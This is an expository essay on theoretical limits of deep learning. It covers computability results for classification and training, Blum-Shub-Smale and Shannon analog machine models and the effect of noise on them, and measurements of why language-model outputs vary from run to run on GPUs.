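*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a Type 1 failure, no program can solve the problem with guaranteed accuracy for every input. In a Type 2 failure, such a program may exist, but no learning algorithm can find it from data.

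Sharp classification on a continuous range of inputs is a Type 1 failure. The paper proves that a classifier is computable exactly when each of its classes is semi-decidable within the set of possible inputs. If the inputs form one connected region, such as all brightness values between 0 and 1, a computable classifier must put every input in the same class. Any other classifier would be discontinuous at some input, and computable functions are continuous. The problem disappears if there are gaps between the classes. For example, if one class contains the numbers between 0 and 1, another contains those between 2 and 3, and no other inputs can occur, a program only has to check whether the input is above or below 1.5.

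The paper also claims that a classifier is not computable whenever two classes come arbitrarily close to each other. This seems too strong. Suppose one class contains the numbers between 0 and 1, the other contains those between 1 and 2, and 1 itself cannot occur. A program can then request closer and closer approximations of the input until it can tell which side of 1 the input is on, and it will always finish. The claim holds only if the point where the classes meet is a possible input. In practice it often is, especially if the classifier needs an extra class for inputs it does not recognise, because that class has to fill the gaps between the others.

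A program that fails on some inputs could still be safe if it warned its user each time, using what programmers call an exit flag. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel have raised the related question of whether autonomous systems can recognise when they cannot solve a task and ask a human for help. On a connected set of inputs, an exact flag fails for the same reason as a sharp classifier. Suppose the flag outputs 1 where the program's answer is within some allowed error and 0 elsewhere. If the flag is computable, it cannot switch between these values. It must be 1 everywhere, which means the program is always within the allowed error and the flag is unnecessary, or 0 everywhere, which means the program never is. According to Boche and colleagues, machines that solve inverse problems also cannot, in general, flag the inputs on which they fail.

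An inexact flag can still be useful. The sign function is −1 for negative numbers, 0 for zero and 1 for positive numbers. It is not computable, but a program can approximate it by $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(x)$, which is within 0.1 of the correct value for every $x$ above 6.4 or below −6.4. A flag could measure $x$ to within 0.1, approve anything measured above 6.5 or below −6.5, and send the rest to a human. It would always finish and never approve a bad answer, though it would sometimes send a good one to a human. Replacing $x$ by $1000x$ in the formula shrinks the uncertain zone a thousandfold. This works because the sign function jumps at a known point. In a complicated inverse problem, finding the dangerous region may be much harder.

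In the preprint of their classification paper, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) concluded that the algorithms Kahneman and Abbeel had in mind cannot exist on digital hardware. In the journal version, they write more cautiously that a self-driving car cannot be guaranteed to ask for help where computability limits its performance, but that it is unclear how much these limits affect performance in practice. They suggest that less strict measures, such as statistical testing, will have to suffice.

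### What a learning algorithm cannot recover

Type 2 failure concerns a learning algorithm that has to recover a neural network from examples the network generates. The paper's theorem covers networks with any common activation function, at least two layers and at least three units in the first layer. For any learning algorithm, any number of examples and any distance, there is a computable network such that, whichever examples it generates, the learned weights are further than that distance from the correct ones. They are also further than that distance from the weights of every other network of the same shape that computes the same function.

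The proof uses networks that have almost the same outputs but very different weights. One network might output 0 everywhere, while the other outputs 0 except for a spike that rises to 0.001 over a distance of one billionth. The outputs never differ by more than 0.001, but the spike has a slope of a million, which requires large weights. Since the two networks generate almost the same data, a computable learning algorithm has to produce almost the same weights for both, and these cannot be close to the right weights for both networks.

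A user would hardly notice the spike, so this theorem has little bearing on how well a trained network performs. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) is similarly limited. It proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the training error for a certain small network, but notes that this result concerns the network's weights and that an algorithm might still approximate the function the network computes.

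Digital machines can do more if small errors in the outputs are acceptable. Boche and colleagues prove that for any allowed error, some algorithm can find a network that matches every training example to within that error, provided that a network of the same shape generated the examples. The algorithm lists all networks with fractional weights and tries them until one fits. It would be too slow to be practical for most networks, and its guarantee doesn't cover new inputs. But if the size of the weights has a known upper limit, the guarantee extends to a region around each training example. If the examples are close enough together, these regions can cover all possible inputs.

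*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves a limit that users are more likely to notice, because it concerns what networks output. For many simple classification problems, every training procedure that fixes the network's shape in advance produces a classifier that is either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that tiny changes to the input can change the answer. Yet accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems. The theorem does not rule out methods that choose the network's shape to suit the problem.

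### Whole numbers remove most of the difficulty

Real digital chips quantize values, replacing a continuous range with a limited set, such as numbers with eight binary places. They do not work with endless lists of approximations. After rescaling, the quantized values are whole numbers, and a program can always tell whether two whole numbers are equal.

Quantization removes most of the failures described above. If a classification problem has finitely many possible inputs, a program can store the correct class for each one in a table, so every classifier is computable. For training, the paper proves that an algorithm can find a network with whole-number weights that exactly matches any set of examples generated by another such network of the same shape. The algorithm can also recover the original network's behaviour on all inputs, given the right examples.

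These theorems show that suitable programs exist, but they do not provide a practical way to find them. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values, each with 256 levels, which gives about $10^{7398}$ possible pictures, so nobody could build the table. The recovery theorem applies even when there is only one training example, so a single well-chosen input can apparently serve as a code for the whole network. This is quite different from learning from ordinary data.

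It can also be hard to know whether the quantized problem still represents the original one. Suppose a program rounds $x$ to the nearest whole number before applying a function $f$. Boche and colleagues prove that, for any uncomputable $f$, no program can decide for every $x$ whether rounding has kept the result within a small enough error. Otherwise, a program could use this test to help compute $f$. Choosing a quantization guaranteed to be faithful is therefore also uncomputable. How much this matters depends on the function. For the sign function, rounding changes the result for inputs between −1/2 and 1/2 (except at 0), and only the edges of these ranges are difficult to decide. For other functions, the difficult inputs may be everywhere.

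Boche and colleagues argue that real numbers matter even though all measurements have finitely many digits, because irrational numbers such as π and √2 come up during a calculation even if it starts with fractions. This argument works well for medical scanners, whose matrices contain sines and cosines. It is less convincing for a simple neural network, because if the weights and inputs are fractions, multiplying, adding and replacing negative sums with zero produce only more fractions.

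### Running a trained network is computable

The negative theorems are about finding solutions, whether by a general solver or by training, and do not cover running a network that is already trained. A trained network's output is computable on a Turing machine if its weights and the simple function between its layers are computable, because each layer only combines computable operations. Boche and colleagues state the corresponding result for Blum-Shub-Smale machines, the idealised machines that calculate exactly with real numbers. Both kinds of machine can therefore, in principle, run a trained network reliably, even if its training procedure was unreliable.

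For a classifier, this guarantee covers the logits. Choosing the highest logit requires comparing them, and a program that has only approximations may be unable to confirm a tie. On a digital chip, the stored weights and inputs are fractions, so for a simple network a program can calculate the logits exactly and apply a fixed rule to ties. Language models also use exponentials, which generally turn fractions into irrational numbers, but a program can still calculate their scores with a known error and settle every comparison that is not an exact tie.

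The theorems therefore leave open the possibility of checking a particular model's output. If a bank's network rejects an applicant, an auditor with the weights and the application can recalculate the score to see whether the bank's computer ran the network correctly. A matching score would show that the computer's output agrees with the reference model, but not that the model assessed the applicant accurately.

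In image reconstruction, the theorem about basis pursuit similarly concerns a solver that must work for every matrix $A$ of a given size, but a hospital's scanner may use only one. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that this general task is much harder than solving one fixed inverse problem, and that an algorithm designed for one problem could use its special properties. A manufacturer might be able to prove an error bound for its own scanner, even though no program can do so for every possible scanner.

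The theorems count against a provider's promise of an automatic method for training an arbitrarily accurate network for any problem of a given type. They are weaker evidence about why existing networks make mistakes. *Limitations of Deep Learning* says that the computational barriers may be unrelated to the instabilities of today's networks, and it leaves open whether those instabilities come from inadequate methods or from deep learning itself.

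## Proofs about ideal and noisy analog machines

A digital program that receives a real number as a list of approximations can never confirm that the number is zero. A machine that stored the number itself could do so with one comparison. Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale defined such a machine in 1989. A Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine stores a real number such as π, with all its digits, in a single memory cell. It adds, multiplies, divides and compares real numbers exactly. Its program is a finite flow chart with boxes for reading the input, calculating, branching after a comparison, moving along the memory and giving the output. A function is BSS-computable if some program delivers its exact value after finitely many steps.

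The equality test gives the BSS machine its extra power. The pseudoinverse is the usual rule for undoing a multiplication by $a$: multiply by $1/a$, or by 0 if $a$ is 0. No Turing machine can compute this rule for every real $a$, because the result jumps at $a = 0$. A BSS machine tests whether $a$ is 0 and takes the correct branch. Boche and colleagues note that the same contrast holds for the pseudoinverse of a matrix, so a BSS machine can find the best least-squares fit for every matrix and a Turing machine cannot.

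### One solver for every matrix

A BSS machine can also handle the two-pixel scanner, which no Turing machine can. If the pixel weights are positive, it compares them, divides 0.9 by the larger one and sets the corresponding pixel to that brightness. If the weights are equal, it always picks the first pixel.

Boche and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any given problem size, one BSS program solves basis pursuit for every real matrix $A$, every list of real measurements $y$ and every positive tolerance $\varepsilon$. Another program does the same for the lasso with a squared misfit,

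$$\min_x \; \lambda\|x\|_1 + \|Ax - y\|_2^2.$$

Turing machines can solve neither problem in this generality.

The proof rewrites basis pursuit in terms of polynomials. The length $\|Ax-y\|_2$ contains a square root, but squaring both sides of the condition removes it:

$$\sum_i \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}x_j - y_i\Big)^2 - \varepsilon^2 \le 0.$$

The magnitudes $|x_j|$ are not polynomials either, so the proof replaces each $x_j$ by a difference $w_j - z_j$ of two nonnegative numbers and minimises the sum of all the $w_j$ and $z_j$. At the minimum, one number in each pair is zero, so their sum equals $|x_j|$. The problem is then to minimise a polynomial over a semialgebraic set, which is a set described by a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities.

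Alfred Tarski found a method that reduces questions about such sets to a finite calculation by removing phrases like "there is an $x$" from statements about polynomials. For example, some real $x$ satisfies $x^2 + bx + c = 0$ exactly when $b^2 - 4c \ge 0$, so a machine can check whether a solution exists without searching for $x$. Later algorithms build on this idea to find the lowest value of a polynomial on a semialgebraic set and a point where it occurs.

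A digital computer can also run these algorithms if the matrix, the measurements and the tolerance are exact fractions, because it can then make every comparison. The BSS machine's advantage therefore depends on irrational inputs supplied with infinite precision.

The algorithm is also very slow. For $s$ polynomials in $n$ variables, the bound on the number of steps contains the factor $s^{2n+1}$. An image of only four pixels needs eight variables and nine polynomials, so this factor is $9^{17}$, or about 17 quadrillion. Boche and colleagues accept that the algorithm may require too much computation and present the theorem as a proof of existence. The solver is also not a neural network. The theorem removes one obstacle to training a reliable network for these problems, but it does not provide a training method.

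The result for basis pursuit needs a slightly looser reading than its wording suggests, because the solution can contain a square root even though the condition no longer does. Take three pixels and two measurements. The first measurement gives $x_1$, the second gives $bx_2$ for some positive $b$, and both come out as 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the only optimal image has

$$x_1 = 1 - \frac{0.1\,b}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}.$$

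A BSS machine cannot compute $\sqrt{1+b^2}$ exactly for every $b$, but it can output a polynomial equation that has this number as a root, or approximate the number as closely as the user likes. BSS machines therefore still differ from Turing machines, which cannot even approximate the solutions for all inputs. The squared lasso avoids the problem because its solutions need only addition, multiplication and division.

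Boche and colleagues conclude that transparent solvers for these problems exist on BSS machines. A BSS machine represents each number in only one way, so its results cannot depend on the representation, and every function it can compute counts as transparent in their sense. The conclusion therefore adds nothing to the solvability theorem.

### Roots, exponentials and complex numbers

Along any one path through its flow chart, a BSS program only adds, multiplies and divides, so its output is a ratio of two polynomials in the input. A program has at most as many finite paths as there are whole numbers, which is too few to give every real input its own path, so some path must apply to a whole interval of inputs. A BSS program therefore cannot compute a function unless it equals a ratio of polynomials on some interval. Boche and colleagues list roots, logarithms and trigonometric functions among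 the functions this excludes, and note that people would expect a practical computer to handle them. A Turing machine can approximate all of them to any accuracy.

The exponential function $e^x$ also falls outside the model. If it equalled a ratio of polynomials on some interval, the two would have to agree everywhere, but $e^x$ eventually outgrows every such ratio. This matters for neural networks because many of them use softmax, which turns logits $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ into probabilities:

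$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \cdots + e^{z_n}}.$$

With two categories and logits $z$ and 0, the first probability is $p = e^z/(e^z+1)$, so $p/(1-p) = e^z$. A machine that computed softmax exactly could therefore compute the exponential exactly, which a BSS machine cannot do.

The guarantee that a BSS machine can run a trained network therefore covers only networks built from BSS-computable functions. Replacing negative sums with zero is one such function, since it takes one comparison. A simple image classifier can also choose a category without softmax, because the highest logit has the highest probability. Language models, however, use softmax inside their layers to calculate how much weight each word gives to the others, so a BSS machine cannot run a standard language model exactly. One could add a module for exponentials, as Boche and colleagues suggest for square roots, but Tarski's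 method would not cover problems that contain exponentials.

Complex numbers cause trouble for a similar reason. A magnetic resonance scanner produces complex measurements, and the magnitude of a complex number $a+bi$ is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. To avoid the root, Boche and colleagues replace this magnitude with $|a|+|b|$ and show that a BSS machine can solve the adjusted basis pursuit problem. The adjustment changes what counts as a good image, because a pixel of magnitude 1 contributes 1 to the total if its value is purely real, but about 1.41 if its real and imaginary parts are equal. Boche and colleagues say that people would not normally make this change in practice.

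Their other approach approximates the original sum of magnitudes by a polynomial, within a chosen error and for images up to a chosen size. The machine can check beforehand whether the true solutions are within that size and stop if they are not. Turing machines cannot provide this kind of reliable warning for inverse problems in general. However, the theorem does not limit how far the approximate solution may be from the true one. Two images can have almost the same total and still look different, as in the two-pixel case.

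### Whether the model describes analog hardware

Analog chips and BSS machines both treat a magnitude as a single object rather than a string of digits, but they otherwise have little in common. A simple circuit with one integrator produces an exponential curve, which a BSS machine cannot compute. No circuit can use voltages to confirm that two numbers are exactly equal, as a BSS machine can.

Boche and colleagues write that it is unclear to what extent a BSS machine could be built, and that the model is therefore not suitable for evaluating current analog hardware. Random noise could make exact processing difficult or impossible. They use the model mainly to set an outer limit. If a BSS machine cannot solve a problem, future analog hardware probably cannot either. This inference is unreliable when the machine fails only because the output must be exact. For example, a BSS machine cannot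 compute square roots exactly, but ordinary circuits approximate them well enough for most purposes.

*The ethics of analog AI* (Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues, 2026) makes the point more strongly. It calls the BSS machine an abstract model that "cannot be physically realized" and leaves open how closely practical hardware can approximate it. It argues that working directly with real numbers offers transparency in theory, but that noise limits the benefit in practice. Gitta Kutyniok, one of the theorem's three authors, also contributed to the paper.

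There is no agreed model of analog computation. For digital machines, the Church-Turing thesis holds that every reasonable model of step-by-step computation can compute the same things as a Turing machine. Blanc (2026) points out in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that no such thesis unifies models of computation with real numbers. Their designers had different aims, and some never intended to describe a physical machine.

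The result that most undermines the BSS machine as a model of hardware comes from Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, who gave it the same lists of approximations that a Turing machine receives and found the same failures on inverse problems. Boche and colleagues reply that this setting ignores the machine's main strength, which is handling real numbers exactly. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it does little to support the model, because a real chip gets its inputs from sensors or converters and its weights from an imperfect writing procedure. The chip is in a worse position than either idealised machine, which can at least obtain closer approximations.

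### A comparator with an error

Imperfect hardware reduces the advantage, as the zero test shows. Engineers would build the test from comparators, circuits that detect which of two voltages is higher. Suppose the circuit measures $x$ with an error of at most $\delta$ and outputs "zero" if the measured value is within $\tau$ of 0. To accept every true zero, $\tau$ must be at least $\delta$. With $\tau = \delta$, the circuit rejects every number further than $2\delta$ from zero but may accept any number closer than that.

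Suppose someone uses this circuit to try to identify every program that never stops, which no Turing machine can do. The number $t_n$ is $2^{-s}$ if program $n$ stops after $s$ steps, and 0 if it never stops, so an exact zero test would be enough. On a scale from 0 to 1 with an error of 0.001, the circuit reliably distinguishes $2^{-8}$, which is about 0.0039, from zero. It may fail to distinguish $2^{-9}$ from zero, because $2^{-9}$ is slightly less than 0.002, twice the error. The circuit can therefore recognise programs that stop within eight steps, which a digital computer can do by running them for eight steps.

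A digital program also cannot distinguish zero from numbers within some tolerance, but its user chooses that tolerance, while the hardware sets the circuit's. Averaging many readings reduces the circuit's error if the errors are random and independent. Halving the error takes four times as many readings, so ten more binary digits take about a million times as many. Averaging does not reduce a fixed offset in the circuit. If the input comes from a sensor, neither machine can recover digits that the sensor did not provide.

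### Shannon's analog computer

A rival account of analog computation starts from the differential analyser, a room-sized mechanical computer that researchers used in the 1930s to solve differential equations. Claude Shannon worked on it as an operator, and in 1941 he described an idealised version called the general purpose analog computer. Its units supply constants, add, multiply and integrate over time, and they can be connected in any pattern.

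Later mathematicians corrected Shannon's analysis and showed that these machines produce exactly the solutions of differential equations of the form $\dot{y} = p(y)$, where $y$ is a list of changing quantities and $p$ a list of polynomials. This covers many functions that BSS machines cannot compute. For example, three integrators can follow the equations

$$\dot{y} = \tfrac{1}{2}z, \qquad \dot{z} = -\tfrac{1}{2}z^3, \qquad \dot{w} = z^2,$$

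starting from $y = z = 1$ and $w = 0$. At time $t$, the first quantity is $\sqrt{1+t}$ and the third is the logarithm of $1+t$. Exponentials, sines and cosines are just as easy.

In this original sense, the machine has to produce the function's value $f(t)$ at time $t$. This rules out some well-known functions, including the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the whole numbers. Olivier Bournez, who wrote the theoretical part of the review by Ulmann and colleagues, prefers a definition closer to ordinary computing. The user enters $x$ as a starting value, and one of the machine's quantities approaches $f(x)$ over time, so waiting longer gives a more accurate answer. The gamma function is computable by this definition.

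With this definition, Bournez and colleagues proved that Shannon's machine and a Turing machine can compute exactly the same real functions to any requested accuracy on a compact domain, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. Bournez concludes that analog computers are not merely noisy, and therefore weaker, digital computers, and that they are not more powerful than Turing machines either.

Because of this equivalence, the digital limits also apply to Shannon's machine. Every function it computes on such a domain is continuous, so it cannot output 1 at zero and 0 everywhere else, but can only produce a very steep slope. Boche and colleagues found that no Turing machine can solve basis pursuit reliably even when the inputs stay below a fixed size, so Shannon's machine should fail on the same inputs. The two idealised analog machines thus lead to opposite conclusions on the same question. Shannon's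 is the more convincing model of real hardware because engineers can buy its parts. But it too is free of noise, and its equations describe an integrator-based computer better than a crossbar.

Machines that can solve the same problems may still differ in speed. An analog machine's speed is hard to measure because a designer can make the integrators run ten times as fast without changing the problem, and in theory there is no limit to this speedup. Bournez and colleagues therefore measure the distance the machine's quantities travel on the way to the answer, which stays the same at any speed. By this measure, an analog machine with a short path corresponds to a fast digital program, where "short" and "fast" mean that the path length and running time grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. In *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, Blanc and Bournez (2023) argue that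 a Turing machine's memory likewise corresponds to the precision with which an analog machine must maintain its quantities, so an analog machine that can maintain only a few digits is like a digital computer with little memory.

### An infinite table in a single weight

According to some theorems, neural networks can compute more than Turing machines can. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs and so can run for many steps. If the weights are fractions, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. If the weights can be any real numbers and the networks handle them exactly, they can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, including whether a given program ever stops, though the number of steps may grow exponentially with the length of the string.

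The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. Suppose a weight, written in base 4, has a 3 as its $n$th digit if program $n$ stops and a 1 if it does not. If the first digit is 3, the weight is at least 5/6, and if it is 1, the weight is at most 1/2. The network can therefore read the digit by checking whether the weight is above 2/3. It then multiplies by 4, subtracts the digit and reads the next one in the same way. The network looks up which programs stop, rather than working it out, in a table that somebody would have had to write into the weight, and no algorithm can produce that table.

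Even if someone supplied the weight, a tiny error would ruin it, because each multiplication by 4 also multiplies the error. An error of 0.001 grows to 0.004, 0.016 and 0.064 over the next three digits, and reaches 0.256 at the fifth. The nearest possible values are only 1/6 away from the dividing line at 2/3, so only the first four digits are reliable. Ulmann and colleagues call such apparent power an artefact of the unphysical assumptions of unlimited precision and noise-free constants.

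### Answers that survive small disturbances

To prove such a general statement, mathematicians must define what it means for a computation to tolerate disturbance. They describe the machine by a rule $f$ that turns its state $x_t$ into its next state $x_{t+1}$, and ask whether the machine ever gets from a state $x$ to a state $y$. For exact machines, no algorithm can answer this question in every case, because the digits of $x$ can encode a program, and reaching $y$ can mean that the program has stopped.

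In the disturbed version of the machine, each step may miss its target by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$|x_{t+1} - f(x_t)| < \varepsilon.$$

Disturbance can only make more states reachable. Blanc calls a system robust if, whenever the exact machine cannot reach $y$, there is some small enough $\varepsilon$ for which the disturbed machine cannot reach it either.

For robust systems, an algorithm can always determine whether the machine reaches $y$ from $x$. In the simplest setting, the states are fractions within a bounded range, and the algorithm runs two searches in parallel. One simulates the exact machine and stops if it reaches $y$. The other tries $\varepsilon = 1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on. For each value, it divides the range of states into small cells and checks whether any chain of possible moves between cells leads from $x$ to $y$. There are finitely many cells, so each check finishes.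 If $y$ is unreachable, robustness guarantees that no such chain exists for some $\varepsilon$, and the second search stops there and returns no.

A robust analog machine of this type cannot decide anything that a Turing machine cannot, because a Turing machine can predict what it will do. Blanc and Bournez connect this result to a relaxed kind of question in logic, where a program must answer yes if a statement is true, must answer no if it is false by at least $\delta$, and may give either answer otherwise. Some problems that no program can decide exactly become decidable in this form. The imperfect comparator answers a question of this type when it separates zero from everything beyond $2\delta$.

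A decidable question can still be very hard. If the machine tolerates an error of $2^{-q(n)}$ on problems of size $n$, where $q$ is a polynomial, a digital computer can predict its behaviour using memory that grows only polynomially with $n$. Problems that can be solved with this much memory form the class PSPACE, and Blanc proves that under some further conditions the prediction problem is as hard as any in the class. As far as anyone knows, the hardest problems in PSPACE take exponentially long to solve. An algorithm for checking whether a robust analog system could ever enter a dangerous state might therefore take too long for an auditor to run.

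### Fixed noise and short memory

This notion of robustness favors analog machines, because it allows $\varepsilon$ to be as small as the problem requires. With a tolerance of $2^{-q(n)}$, larger problems need quieter hardware, but the noise on a real chip stays roughly the same regardless of problem size.

Maass and Orponen (1998), *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, analysed recurrent networks with fixed noise that must give the right answer with a probability that stays clearly above one half, however long the input. Under quite mild conditions on the noise, such a network can recognise only what a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can. If noise blurs values closer than about 0.01, a unit with a range from 0 to 1 has about 100 distinguishable states, and three units together have about a million. A finite automaton can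 check whether a string contains an even number of ones, but not whether a string of any length contains as many ones as zeros, because the difference it has to store can grow without limit.

Every real digital computer also has a finite number of states, but each bit of memory added doubles that number without requiring the existing memory to be more precise. Doubling the number of distinguishable states in an analog unit means halving its noise. Analog designers can add units instead, so this theorem alone does not put analog hardware at a large disadvantage.

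Normally distributed noise is worse for the network because it has no upper limit. At every step it has some chance, perhaps tiny, of moving the network from any state to any other. Maass and Sontag (1999), in *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distributions Cannot Recognize Arbitrary Regular Languages*, proved that a recurrent network with such noise cannot even tell whether its input contains an odd number of ones. Except on a finite number of short strings, its answer can depend only on a fixed number of the most recent symbols.

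The reason is that small chances of error add up. Suppose a network stores "even" or "odd" and noise flips the stored value with probability $p$ at each step. After $n$ steps the value is correct with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + (1-2p)^n\big).$$

For $p = 0.001$, this is about 91 percent after 100 steps and 57 percent after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards one half.

The same argument applies to a digital memory cell, because its voltage is noisy too, but a digital designer can make $p$ extremely small. If the noise has to exceed ten standard deviations to flip a bit, the probability is below $10^{-23}$ per step, and the cell could run for trillions of steps with almost no chance of a flip. The theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit, but in practice the two kinds of hardware differ in the size of $p$. An analog designer can reduce $p$ in the same way by storing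 only two well-separated values, which makes the memory digital.

The limits on memory also matter less for networks that process each input once and then start afresh, such as image classifiers. Maass and Sontag give a method for building feedforward networks that withstand this type of noise.

### The claim that analog could be more trustworthy

In *The Shared Prosperity Internet*, a proposal for future communication networks, Cabrera, Hofmann, Boche and colleagues (2026) postulate that analog implementations "could surpass conventional digital designs in specific metrics" of trustworthiness. They offer no theorem or measurement to support this, and they acknowledge that noise would remain a challenge even if a task turned out to be computable on analog hardware.

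A defender of the claim could begin with the tasks that digital machines provably cannot perform with a guarantee. Cabrera and colleagues mention one that is relevant to safety, determining whether an intelligent jammer is attacking a communication system. Boche and others showed earlier that BSS machines can detect such attacks in certain settings where Turing machines cannot. If analog hardware came close enough to the ideal, it might offer certificates that no digital system can. The defender also does not need analog hardware to be better on every measure. Cabrera and colleagues treat delay as part of trustworthiness because people lose their sense of control when a machine responds late. Kiener and colleagues add that analog chips can process sensor signals without first converting them or sending them to a distant server, which would reduce delay and keep personal data on the device.

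The part of this argument about certificates has little support. The BSS theorems show that a machine with exact real numbers would have an advantage, but the advantage disappears once the inputs are approximations. Defending the argument would require a theorem showing that the advantage survives a realistic level of noise, and the existing theorems about noise count against this. They do not prove that every conceivable physical device obeys the same limits as a Turing machine, since each theorem depends on its own model of the machine and its errors. But nobody has shown how a guarantee that requires confirming an exact zero could hold on hardware that cannot do so.

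The theorems hardly bear on the points about delay and privacy, which do not depend on exact real numbers. A theory that treats all polynomial resource use alike cannot distinguish a chip that responds in a microsecond from one that takes a millisecond. It also does not account for the thousandfold energy saving that, according to Cabrera and colleagues, analog and biological computers could offer. An analog design could therefore respond faster than a digital one, or use less energy at the same error rate, without contradicting any of these proofs. Engineers would have to measure both designs to establish this.

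## Measurements of repeatability on digital hardware

A language model usually gives two different answers when asked the same question twice, even though it runs on digital chips. Much of this variation is deliberate. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software picks one at random. Users can turn off this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The answers still vary, because digital chips round their results and the software changes the order of additions to save time.

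### Why the order of addition matters

Digital chips usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. With three significant digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 gives 1,250, because the exact sum of 1,253.4 does not fit. Rounding makes the result of a longer sum depend on its order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by an AI company, gives an extreme example:

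$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near $10^{20}$ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ changes nothing. The second sum keeps the 0.1 because the large numbers cancel before it is added. The company also added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero.

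Language models often use BF16, a shorter format with 16 bits per number. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. Adding 0.0016 to 1 therefore gives 1 again, and adding 0.0027 to that result still gives 1. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller steps, both orders give the same result. The example comes from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how number formats affect reproducibility.

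### How other people's requests change the order

Most large networks run on GPUs, chips with many small processors (cores) that work in parallel. A kernel is a GPU program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch to keep the cores busy. The best way to divide the work among the cores depends on the batch size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers and two cores. If the row is the only one in the batch, each core adds two of the numbers and the chip combines the results. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work for both cores without splitting rows, so each core adds up whole rows from left to right. Suppose the row is 1, 0.003, 0.0016 and 0.0027, and the chip rounds every sum to BF16. The row adds up to 1.0078 when it is alone in the batch, but to 1 in a batch of four.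 Real kernels usually keep running totals in FP32 and round only the final result to BF16. The order then changes the result less often, but it still does when a total lies close to a rounding boundary.

When Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. This counts against a common explanation among engineers, that runs differ because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. If the chip adds each core's result as it arrives, a different order can change the total. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel work. Kernels that add results in order of arrival use an operation called an atomic add, but according to Thinking Machines, running a trained language model normally involves none.

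Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested repeatability on several models and types of GPU. Outputs were identical to the last bit when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and number of GPUs sharing each layer were held fixed. Two A100 GPUs from different cloud companies also agreed exactly, so small manufacturing differences between digital chips of one type did not affect the outputs. The number of other requests in the batch could affect the result, but their content never did. The one exception to repeatability was in some models with weights stored as integers. One kernel that converted those weights back to floating-point numbers used atomic adds, and its results changed from run to run. The same model was repeatable with a different kernel.

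A digital server normally produces the same outputs when the whole batch of requests is the same. Users control only their own requests, so the outputs look random to them.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that serving software also selects kernels and their settings according to the number of tokens in the batch, so results can change even if each kernel always adds in the same order. GPU types also differ in how their hardware adds. The A100's matrix circuits, for example, add eight BF16 products at a time to a running total, and this grouping is fixed in the silicon. Different GPU types also approximate exponentials and square roots differently. In Cankaya's tests, major updates to the kernel library changed the values inside the network by 1 to 5 percent.

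### From one token to a different answer

A rounding difference usually shifts a language model's scores too little to affect which token comes next. But the model generates each token from the ones before it, so a single changed token can alter the rest of the output.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference was harmless here, but a similar difference might cause an error in a calculation or in code.

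Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again at six requests per second, so that the server grouped them into batches. In most cases, the two answers to each request matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, almost no tokens matched.

The outputs of two runs first differ where two tokens are nearly tied. Read noise similarly changes the answer of the two-weight network when its sum is close to the threshold. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In another run, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Many such near-ties occur in the output of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

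Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The software always picked the most probable token. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings, or about 2.7 problems. The length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The ordinary models' accuracy varied by less than 2 points. In FP32, accuracy on these problems did not vary for any of the four models.

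This very small set of problems exaggerates the effect. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point in BF16, although over 90 percent of its answers differed between settings at some token. A model's average score can therefore be stable while its individual answers change, so the average is of little use to someone whose loan application depends on one answer.

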